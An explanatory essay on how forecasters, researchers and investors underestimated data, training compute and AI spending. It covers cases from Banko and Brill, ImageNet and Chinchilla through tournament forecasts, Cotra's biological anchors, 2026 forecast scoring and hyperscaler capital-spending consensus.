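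The experiment also showed the limits of data. Banko and Brill examined the errors that one method still made after training on a billion words, and judged that more text might fix 57% of them. Another 42% needed information that the method didn't use, such as a distant word or the meaning of the sentence, so more text would not have fixed them.

Wrongly labeled data could also reduce accuracy. Banko and Brill trained ten versions of a program on a million words, used them to label new text, and kept the labels on which all ten agreed. With 100 million words of this text, accuracy on "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2%, but with 500 million it fell to 95.9%, below the starting figure. For most tasks, someone would have to pay for correct labels. Banko and Brill calculated that checking the part of speech of every word in a billion-word text would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15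 million, though they thought better tools could reduce this enormously.

### ImageNet

As a graduate student, Fei-Fei Li built a dataset of 9,000 images in 101 categories, mostly by checking the labels herself, and found that vision programs did better with larger and more varied sets. When she became an assistant professor at Princeton in 2007, she decided to build a dataset covering nearly every kind of object that people can name. She drew up a list of about 22,000 categories using WordNet, a database that organizes English words by meaning, which her colleague, the linguist Christiane Fellbaum, had spent twenty years helping to build.

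Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how Fei-Fei Li's team collected and labeled the pictures for ImageNet. They found pictures with image search engines and planned to have Princeton students check the labels, but calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut the time to about two years. Three people looked at each of the 14 million images in the final set, for a total of at least 42 million judgments.

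Li says a mentor told her she had "taken this idea way too far," and that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data." These are her recollections, and founders of successful projects tend to remember the doubters. But two of her collaborators describe the same attitude in Princeton Engineering's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*. Olga Russakovsky says that "prestige comes from building models," and that most people wondered why collecting a dataset would be intellectually interesting. Jia Deng says the idea that data could be used to build artificial intelligence was "a very bold hypothesis" at the time. The conference that accepted the ImageNet paper in 2009 made it a poster rather than a talk.

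To attract attention, Li's team started an annual contest in 2010 using 1.4 million of the images, sorted into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each picture and scored a point if one was right. For two years the doubters seemed to be right, and Li began to wonder whether she had been wrong. The winners used support vector machines, a well-established method, and the 2011 winner did barely better than the 2010 winner.

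In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a neural network, later called AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with about 25% for the previous year's winner. Fei-Fei Li had thought of neural networks as a "dusty artifact" and had not built ImageNet with them in mind.

AlexNet needed labeled data, graphics chips and a neural network. The 2010 and 2011 contests are good evidence that the data alone wasn't enough, since older methods had the same pictures and gained little from them. The design of the network wasn't enough either. Yann LeCun had built similar networks in the 1990s, and banks used them to read checks, but they did poorly on larger and more complex images. The network LeCun described in 1998 had 60,000 parameters, and AlexNet had 60 million. Hinton's students could train one that large because two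 graphics chips did the work hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor, so a week of training on the chips would have taken years on the processor.

Few people had expected much from the chips. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, software that lets programmers use its graphics chips for other kinds of calculation. Downloads peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had hoped scientists would use CUDA for work such as weather simulation, and wasn't thinking specifically about neural networks. Neural networks became its most valuable use and, as with the first computers, the people estimating demand had not considered that use.

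The people who doubted ImageNet were right that the programs they knew could do little with it, but they were wrong to judge the dataset by those programs. When several inputs are useful only in combination, testing one of them alone can make it look worthless, even if the test is fair.

### Chinchilla

AlexNet persuaded many researchers that scale mattered, but some of them then put most of their additional compute into larger models and too little into training on more text.

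Kaplan and colleagues published a rule in 2020 under which a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from the same year, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about the same amount of text.

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and concluded that both should grow about 3.2-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. They tested this by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, but it was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many. It beat Gopher on most tests, and scored 67.5% against 60% on an exam covering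 57 subjects. It also took much less compute to run, because a smaller model needs fewer operations for each token.

People who valued compute highly had underrated data. This error was milder than Pierce's, since Kaplan's team had studied data carefully and included it in their formula. But they gave it too little weight, and for about two years developers used a lot of expensive compute to train models that were too large for the amount of text they learned from.

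Developers have since moved well past Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, or about 4,500 tokens per parameter for the version with 8 billion parameters. This is a poor use of a training budget under Chinchilla's formula, but the formula leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects heavy use can save money by training a small model for longer.

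The quality of the text has also improved. Patel and Han compared datasets from different years at the same training budget, so the gain they measured came from better text rather than more text.

Developers also increasingly use models to produce training data. To train Qwen3, Alibaba used earlier models to write textbook-style passages, questions with answers, and code. This is risky because a program trained on its own mistakes can get worse, as Banko and Brill's experiment with automatic labels showed. In mathematics and programming, developers can reduce the risk by having another program check the answers. DeepSeek used this approach in 2025 for R1-Zero, which learned to reason by attempting problems and receiving a reward for correct answers, without first studying worked solutions. Because the model generated these attempts itself, its training data was partly a product of compute.

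Forecasters often cite a shortage of text as a reason to expect AI training to slow down. If they count only the text that people have already written, they will underestimate the supply of data in subjects where a computer can check the answers. In other subjects, such as history or law, developers still depend much more on people to write the text and judge its quality.

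## Forecasts of computing power for AI training, 2018 to 2026

Since 2018, forecasters have written down how much computing power there would be for AI training, or what it would cost, by a given date, and some of those dates have now passed. These forecasts are better evidence of what people expected than sales plans, book reviews and recollections about computers, electricity or data, which show expectations only indirectly.

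### Arguments that growth had to stop

In May 2018 OpenAI published "AI and Compute," in which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez measured the compute used in the largest AI training runs since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000-fold and was doubling every 3.4 months, which is growth of about 11.5-fold a year. They thought it would be a mistake to assume that this growth would soon end.

Two months later, Ryan Carey argued in a note for AI Impacts, a research group, that growth in training compute had to slow. Chips were getting cheaper much more slowly than training runs were growing, so the cost of the largest run was rising several-fold a year. If that continued, he wrote, one run would cost about $200 billion, or 1% of American GDP, by 2023 or 2024. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser reached a similar conclusion in a January 2022 report for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.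 They cited the cost of training, the supply of chips and the difficulty of making so many processors work together, and they thought the slowdown might already have begun.

Carey, Lohn and Musser were right about the trend they examined, since nobody spent $200 billion on a training run in 2024. But compute kept growing very fast. Epoch AI has measured fivefold yearly growth since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same rate for the most compute-intensive models. Over five years, the rate from 2018 would multiply compute by about 200,000, and the later rate multiplies it by about 3,000. Their argument against the 2018 rate continuing was good, but it had almost no bearing on whether compute could grow at the later rate.

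Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI later made a similar calculation. According to Fortune (2024), he warned that the hardware for a single training run could theoretically cost more than US GDP around the mid-2030s. Slower growth had moved the limit about ten years into the future.

Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median forecast for one deadline of the question *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* was about 17,000 petaFLOPS-days. (One petaFLOPS-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) The answer was 13,500, so the median was 26% too high. This was a small error, because compute was growing fivefold a year, a rate at which it rises by 26% in less than two months. The answer also fell well inside the middle half of the forecasts, which ran from 7,700 to 37,000. People who followed training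 runs closely could evidently make good forecasts, though one deadline is limited evidence.

The growth in compute came mostly from larger budgets. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of the final training run for 45 models from chip depreciation and energy use. This cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% range of 2.0 to 3.1. Using cloud rental prices instead roughly doubled the estimates but gave nearly the same growth rate, 2.6-fold a year.

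Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate of spending growth is higher, at 3.5-fold a year. Epoch also finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives growth of 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured growth in compute. Spending accounts for about three-quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale, so forecasters of compute had to predict how much companies would be willing to spend on it.

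### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute asked that question in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts. The other 89 were experts on AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. Participants worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their forecasts over four stages. The organizers rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

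Superforecasters and experts estimated how much compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The median forecast for 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that only 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts answered each question about AI inputs. Just five or six of those experts specialized in AI, so the expert median mostly reflects the views of people in other fields.

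Both medians were too low. In a companion analysis, Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' figure for 2024 was already too low when they submitted it, if Epoch AI is right that GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in August 2022. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2023 cost $61 million. If that cost grew 2.4-fold, it would reach about $146 million in 2024, roughly four times the superforecasters' median and more than twice the experts'.

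The forecasters had an excuse, because OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4 or said what it cost, but the question covered unreleased models too. Some even cited the secrecy of the most expensive experiments as a reason for a lower forecast, when it should have made them worry that they were underestimating current spending.

Hadshar calculated the growth rates implied by the forecasts for 2024 and 2050. The table compares these rates with Epoch AI's figures and shows how much growth each would produce over five years.

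| | Growth a year | Multiple after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, spending on the largest run | 6.4% to 11% | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Experts, spending on the largest run | 5.7% to 19.5% | 1.3 to 2.4 |
| Epoch AI's assumption in 2023, spending | 34% to 91.4% | 4.3 to 26 |
| Cottier and colleagues, cost since 2016 | 140% | 80 |
| Epoch AI in 2026, training cost | 250% | 525 |
| Epoch AI in 2026, training compute | 400% | 3,125 |

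This comparison is a bit unfair to the forecasters, because their rates are averages over 26 years. Nobody could sustain growth of 140% a year for that long, and a forecaster might have expected a boom followed by decades of little change. But the dollar amounts they forecast were also low. The superforecasters' medians imply that spending doubles every 8.4 years, rising from $35 million in 2024 to about $300 million in 2050. If costs kept growing 140% a year after 2023, the cost of the largest training run passed $300 million in 2025.

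Epoch AI extrapolated from historical data, but its assumption was also far below the growth it later measured. It was still much closer than the forecasts of the tournament's participants.

### Why the forecasts were low

Hadshar quotes many arguments from the teams' written summaries of their reasoning. People with low forecasts mostly multiplied the cost of current projects by a modest amount. People with high forecasts considered what technology companies could afford, or what countries had spent on projects such as the Apollo program, and assumed that spending would grow quickly toward that level.

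Several participants thought costs had stopped rising. One team wrote that training cost "seems to have been stuck in the $10M figure" for several years. Another calculated that if OpenAI's trend from 2018 had continued, the largest experiment of 2021 would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. This showed that OpenAI's trend had not held, but the team concluded that costs had flattened without considering that they might be following a slower exponential trend.

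The same team also cited Carey's note as evidence that growth could last only a few more years. But Carey's deadline assumed that costs had been climbing at the 2018 rate, and the team had just shown that they hadn't. If the largest run still cost millions of dollars rather than hundreds of millions, developers could increase spending much more before they reached the budgets of the biggest companies.

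Other participants expected falling chip prices and better algorithms to offset the added cost of larger models, or even to reduce the cost of the largest training run. Developers used the cheaper compute to train larger models and also increased their budgets. These participants had assumed that developers wanted a fixed amount of computing and would keep the savings, much as people who estimated demand for computers in the 1940s had done.

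Some teams concluded from the Chinchilla result, then only a few months old, that a shortage of text would hold back training. One predicted that "GPT-4 will likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla." By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, more than 30 times as much as Chinchilla. The team had read the research correctly, but developers responded to the shortage by finding more data.

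Some of the reasons for the lower forecasts were financial. Meta and Google were cutting costs, and one team wrote that the days of "easy money" might be over. A participant suggested that the recent spending was "just researchers showing off" and that companies would soon spend more sensibly. These views were more reasonable at the time than they look now, because the tournament closed in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the teams with higher forecasts had already pointed to strong competition between rich companies and expected spending to rise as AI began to make money.

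Discussion was meant to spread good information, but it made the experts' forecasts worse. Their initial figures were more accurate and much higher than the superforecasters'. After the two groups exchanged arguments, the experts lowered their figures, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little. The experts may have deferred to people with better forecasting records, or they may have found the arguments for low spending persuasive.

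### How the tournament's forecasts scored

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what actually happened on four questions about AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
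| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters gave these four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. The same advances in language models produced all four, so it would be fairer to count them as one large surprise than as four separate errors.

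The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. So the forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general, or even about all general-purpose inputs, since hydrogen can serve as a fuel or as a raw material for many industries.

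Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat predicting no change, and no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

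That result reflects poorly on expert judgment, though the institute explains that the choice of questions favored the simple methods. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change forecast does well on such questions but would have done very badly on training compute.

Forecasters who extend a trend must also choose which trend to extend. Someone who extended OpenAI's trend in 2018 would have overestimated compute about 65-fold after five years, measured against growth of fivefold a year, while extending the apparent plateau of 2018 to 2021 would have led to a large underestimate. A longer record with more models would have given a much better forecast than either, but researchers published most of the work on such a record after 2021, and deciding which models to include takes some judgment.

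### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra had made much higher forecasts two years before the tournament. In a 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, she estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods. She based this estimate on "biological anchors", such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime or that all animals' brains performed over the course of evolution.

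She then forecast when a developer could afford that much, using the relationship

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in FLOP per dollar × algorithmic progress

in which each term is a yearly multiple. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

Cotra expected a training run to cost $1 billion by 2025. The rate that Cottier and colleagues measured gives about $350 million for that year, so her forecast was probably too high by a factor of about three. It was still closer than the superforecasters' figure for 2024, which they made with two more years of evidence. Her more conservative estimate of $300 million appears to have been very close. In August 2022 she became less confident in the billion-dollar run because technology companies' shares had fallen, but faster growth followed.

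Hadshar found that a dollar spent on chips already bought more compute in 2023 than either Cotra or the superforecasters had expected it to buy a year or two later. Cotra's forecast was closer, at about five times the superforecasters' figure. Much of that difference arose because Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get, while the superforecasters' tournament asked about retail prices.

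Her forecasts for the years after 2025 look less accurate so far. She expected spending on the largest run to double about every two years until 2040, which is growth of about 1.4-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's total spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These figures include the cost of serving customers and running experiments, so they don't measure the largest run directly, but they show no sign of growth slowing to the rate she forecast.

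In February 2026 the writer Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He used a comparison by John Crox, who had checked Cotra's assumptions and a 2023 update by Tom Davidson against Epoch AI's data.

| Yearly multiple | Forecast | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | about 2.8 (implied by the other two rows) | 3.6 |
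| Algorithmic progress | about 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Over five years, effective compute would grow about 600-fold at the forecast rate and about 140,000-fold at the measured rate. Alexander concluded that Cotra had been "pretty close" on spending and chip prices but had made a huge mistake about algorithms. Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030 for human-level AI.

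Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed that compute requirements would halve more slowly, every two to three and a half years, because researchers can improve more easily on a narrow test than on the broad abilities that transformative AI would need.

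A halving every 16 months means progress of about 1.7-fold a year. Even if Cotra had used that figure unchanged, she would have closed less than a third of the gap between 1.3 and 3.0 on a logarithmic scale. Most of the error came from relying on AlexNet. Alexander explains that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten depending on the task, and that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements.

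One critic replied that Alexander had been too kind. Multiplying several rough guesses works when each is wrong by a factor of two or so, because some errors cancel out. It fails when a guess has no connection to reality, and the critic thought this was true of the anchors. The evolutionary anchor, for example, consists mostly of computation by nematode worms. Alexander thinks the extreme anchors roughly canceled out, but the critic saw them as a sign that the method produced nonsense.

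This is a reasonable objection to Cotra's date for transformative AI, which depends on how much compute such a system needs. Nobody will know that until someone builds one. The objection doesn't affect her forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. We can check those separately, and they are the part of her report that bears on whether people underrate compute.

The critic also argued that progress had sped up because developers learned to let models use more compute while answering a question. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to these "reasoning" models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, though each answer costs much more to produce. Cotra's calculation left out this new use for compute, much as the early computer makers had overlooked payroll as a use for computers.

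### Was the error about methods or compute?

How much of Cotra's error came from compute and how much from algorithms depends on the growth rate used for physical compute. Alexander's table suggests that she understood compute and underrated clever methods, the opposite of what one would expect from Sutton's bitter lesson. If physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year, algorithms account for about three-quarters of her error on a logarithmic scale. If it grew fivefold, Epoch AI's rate for leading language models, and the figure for algorithms stays the same, compute accounts for about 40%.

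Some of the progress listed as algorithmic in the table also depended on compute, because most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed appears only in large training runs. In very small runs of about 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the changes they tested improved efficiency 7.9-fold compared with an LSTM. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data and a few other techniques brought the gain to less than 100-fold, compared with the 3,360-fold that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated for 2023 compute budgets.

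Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms improved efficiency perhaps 20-fold in about ten years, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law would bring. A developer who stayed with small models would therefore have gained little from a decade of algorithmic research. If physical compute had grown as slowly as Cotra expected, measured algorithmic progress would probably have been slower too, so multiplying the two growth rates as if they were independent makes little sense.

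This doesn't fully excuse Cotra's forecast, however. Most of the gain that depends on scale came from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, which developers had already done by 2020. Cotra wanted to know how far methods would improve on those of 2020, so both the old and the new models in her comparison would be Transformers, and their growing advantage over LSTMs is irrelevant. The main later change that depends on scale is the Chinchilla correction, which gives a gain of about 3.7-fold at 2023 budgets.

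The 3.0 in Alexander's table may thus be too high for the question Cotra was asking. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, argues that improvements to the core learning method since the Transformer add up to less than tenfold from 2018 onward, or about 30% a year, which is almost exactly Cotra's forecast. Its author admits to writing it quickly and having no experience training language models, but the argument draws heavily on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

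According to the essay, much of the remaining progress came from better data, from techniques that let models handle longer texts, and from fitting the software to particular chips. It tests this account on nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2, a language model OpenAI trained in 2019. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. The essay's rough breakdown is

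600 = 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning methods) × 2.5 (software optimization) × 8 (better data)

Everything except hardware accounts for a factor of 100 over seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year. That is well above Cotra's figure and well below 3.0. The individual factors are guesses, and a model that costs $73 is weak evidence about the largest training runs.

The published estimates differ partly because they cover different things:

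| Estimate | Yearly multiple | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast | about 1.3 | Compute needed for transformative AI, from 2020 methods |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | about 1.3 | Core learning methods since 2018 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Selected methods from 2012 to 2023, compared with an LSTM, at the largest budgets |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 2.8 | All improvements in predicting text, 2012 to 2023 |
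| Dario Amodei's guess in 2025 | about 4 | Better methods and more efficient use of hardware |

According to the essay, Amodei's figure may include some double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity in use drops from 60% to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for one another. Its engineers then bring the share back to 60%. The company could call this a 1.5-fold improvement in methods, but an outsider who had already counted the new chips at 60% would count the same gain twice by adding that improvement.

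Broader measures tend to give higher figures. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. This puts old and new models on one scale even if they never took the same test, so researchers can ask how much less compute a newer model needed to reach the same capability. Their estimates of algorithmic progress were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

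Benchmarks can detect gains that never show up in next-token error, such as those from training a model to reason or follow instructions. But one number can't fully describe a model. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images, probably because Anthropic had concentrated on code.

Cotra needed a broad measure because a developer trying to build transformative AI would use every available improvement, including better data. Her figure of 1.3 was too low for that purpose, even if it was about right for learning methods alone. The improvements she underestimated depended on money and computing power as well as clever ideas. Developers paid for much of the better data, and researchers needed large training runs to discover that their models had been too big for their data.

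### AI forecasts scored in 2026

More recent forecasts mostly concern what AI can do, and few predict how much compute it will use. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

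Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, included his own forecasts among those that underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but models scored 53% a year before that. Both forecasts were more optimistic than most others from the same panel.

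The largest error was about mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an important open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

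Revenue also grew faster than superforecasters expected. They predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic together would be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. But Todd's median forecast of $225 billion may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

Todd scored the forecasts in October, which makes the record look somewhat more one-sided than it is. A forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low before then, but it can't prove too high until the year is over, so he could count only the forecasts that were already too low. This can't explain errors as large as the one on FrontierMath, but it is a good reason to score the whole set again in January.

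Other reviews found smaller errors, or errors in the opposite direction. Epoch AI scored a survey that asked people to predict 2025 results on five benchmarks related to AI research, and found the median forecast mostly right. The typical respondent was something like a junior AI professional who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2040, so the group was more open to fast progress than most.

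In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, which describes AI surpassing humans within a few years. They estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had described, and later raised this to about 75%. But they had underestimated how much AI companies would earn. In their scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

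Todd attributes many of his own errors to forecasting halfway between two trends. AI capabilities began to improve faster in 2024, and early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last or progress would return to the earlier trend. Choosing the midpoint was a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, but it guaranteed that his forecasts would be too low if the faster trend continued, which it did. The tournament's participants had faced a similar choice in 2022, when they had to decide whether a few years of flat costs were temporary or would last.

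## Investors and the spending on AI data centers

Investors have a strong reason to estimate spending on compute correctly, because they can lose a great deal by underestimating it, while forecasters in a tournament lose very little. The financial analysts who advise investors still underestimated capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Some analysts also doubted that the spending would pay off, and they may yet prove right.

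### Nvidia's early work on CUDA

Nvidia began investing in general computing on its graphics chips in 2004, according to company slides presented by Baratault (2008), and released a test version of its CUDA software in 2006. In the *NVIDIA Q4 Earnings Call Transcript* (2009), Jensen Huang, the chief executive, told analysts that CUDA had more than 25,000 developers and could make some calculations 100 times faster. The analysts mostly asked about unsold chips, profit margins and cheap laptops. Shawn Webster of J.P. Morgan did ask how much Nvidia earned from Tesla, its chips for this kind of computing. The chief financial officer said "several million dollars" in the quarter, and promised a separate figure once the amount became significant.

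Nvidia's revenue that quarter was $481 million, 60% less than a year earlier, and Tesla brought in roughly 1% of it. In the middle of a financial crisis, analysts had good reason to ask about the other 99%. They showed little interest in CUDA but no hostility to it, and showing little interest in a product is not the same as forecasting how it will do. The call is therefore weak evidence that investors underrated CUDA.

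### Forecasts that were too low three years running

The evidence is much better for recent years, because analysts now publish forecasts of each large cloud company's capital spending. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) reports that at the start of both 2024 and 2025, the average of these forecasts, called the consensus estimate, implied that spending would grow roughly 20% that year. It grew more than 50% both times.

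Yearly totals from Vanguard show the size of such errors in dollars. Neither company lists the cloud companies it counts, so the two groups may differ slightly.

| Year | Capital spending | Growth | Spending if growth had been 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $159 billion | 21% | |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% | |
| 2024 | $241 billion | 56% | $185 billion |
| 2025 | $416 billion | 73% | $289 billion |

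The forecast for 2024 was reasonable, because spending had just fallen and had grown about 17% a year since 2020. The forecast for 2025 is harder to defend, because it implied that growth would drop back to about 20% after a year at 56%.

Analysts made a similar error about 2026. In August 2025, Nguyen and Bary reported in *A $400 billion bonanza?* that the consensus forecast was that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would spend $402 billion in 2026, only about $50 billion more than expected for 2025. Analysts at Roth Capital Partners called this conservative, since spending had risen by $81 billion in 2024 and was on course to rise by $115 billion in 2025. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the spending these four companies have since announced. The table also includes later estimates from Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026*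 (2026) and a Goldman forecast reported by Sina Finance (2026).

| Date | Figure for 2026 | Companies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Consensus: $402 billion | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Nguyen and Bary |
| December 2025 | Consensus: $527 billion | Large cloud companies, not listed | Goldman Sachs |
| January 2026 | Company plans: over $640 billion | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Fitzgerald |
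| August 2026 | Consensus: $794 billion | Large US cloud companies, not listed | Goldman Sachs |
| September 2026 | Goldman's forecast: $800 billion | The same four and Oracle | Sina Finance |
| October 2026 | Company plans: $720–740 billion | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Fitzgerald |

The first and last rows are the fairest comparison because they cover the same companies. The August 2025 consensus was about 45% below what these companies now plan to spend. Differences in how people count leased equipment might explain a small part of the gap. The companies had already spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, including over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

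The companies underestimated their own spending too. In January, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta planned to spend about $505 billion between them, taking the middle of each range. By October this had risen to about $560 billion, or 11% more. (The January figure for Microsoft is Fitzgerald's estimate.)

Microsoft was a partial exception. In October it cut its planned spending for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering data center capacity. Its third-quarter spending was also lower than analysts had predicted, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). The company said it still had more demand than it could meet, so analysts seem to have overestimated how fast it could get the equipment.

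### Why the consensus lags

An analyst usually starts with what a company has said about its plans, builds a spreadsheet model of its business, and publishes a forecast. Data firms such as FactSet then average the forecasts into a consensus. Suppose ten analysts each expect a company to spend $100 billion and it announces $150 billion. If six of them raise their forecasts to $150 billion immediately and the other four take a few weeks, the consensus in the meantime is $130 billion.

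Slow updating explains a lag of weeks, but not why the forecasts for 2026 were far too low months before any company gave a number. Companies typically announce a figure for the year in January or February, and analysts have only hints until then. By August 2025, Meta had said that its spending would grow in 2026, but not by how much. In October 2026, Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet said its spending would "increase significantly." Analysts have to turn these phrases into numbers, and they have tended to choose low ones.

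The consensus for 2027 followed the same pattern. Long (2026), writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that in June 2026 analysts expected spending growth to fall from 84% in 2026 to 22% in 2027. Goldman Sachs expected 45%. Zhao (2026), also writing for Wallstreetcn, reports that between January and September, analysts raised their combined 2026 and 2027 estimate for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle by about 66%, from $1.14 trillion to $1.89 trillion.

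Goldman also thought its own forecast for 2027, which was still above the consensus, was closer to what professional investors expected. If so, investors were less surprised than the published consensus suggests. An investor who has watched analysts raise their forecasts for two years can adjust the next one upward.

Company filings sometimes give better hints about future spending than executives' comments do. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital spending for the year. These agreements run for several years and include energy and other supplies, so they don't translate directly into a forecast. But a sharp slowdown in spending in 2027 would be very hard to reconcile with them.

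Capital spending is also an imperfect measure of AI investment, and an even worse measure of compute. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud business. Goldman estimated that the $794 billion consensus overstated AI investment in the United States by about $200 billion because it included other projects and foreign sites. Goldman also estimated that the consensus understated AI investment worldwide by about the same amount. A TrendForce total that adds ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to the five American companies is $957 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

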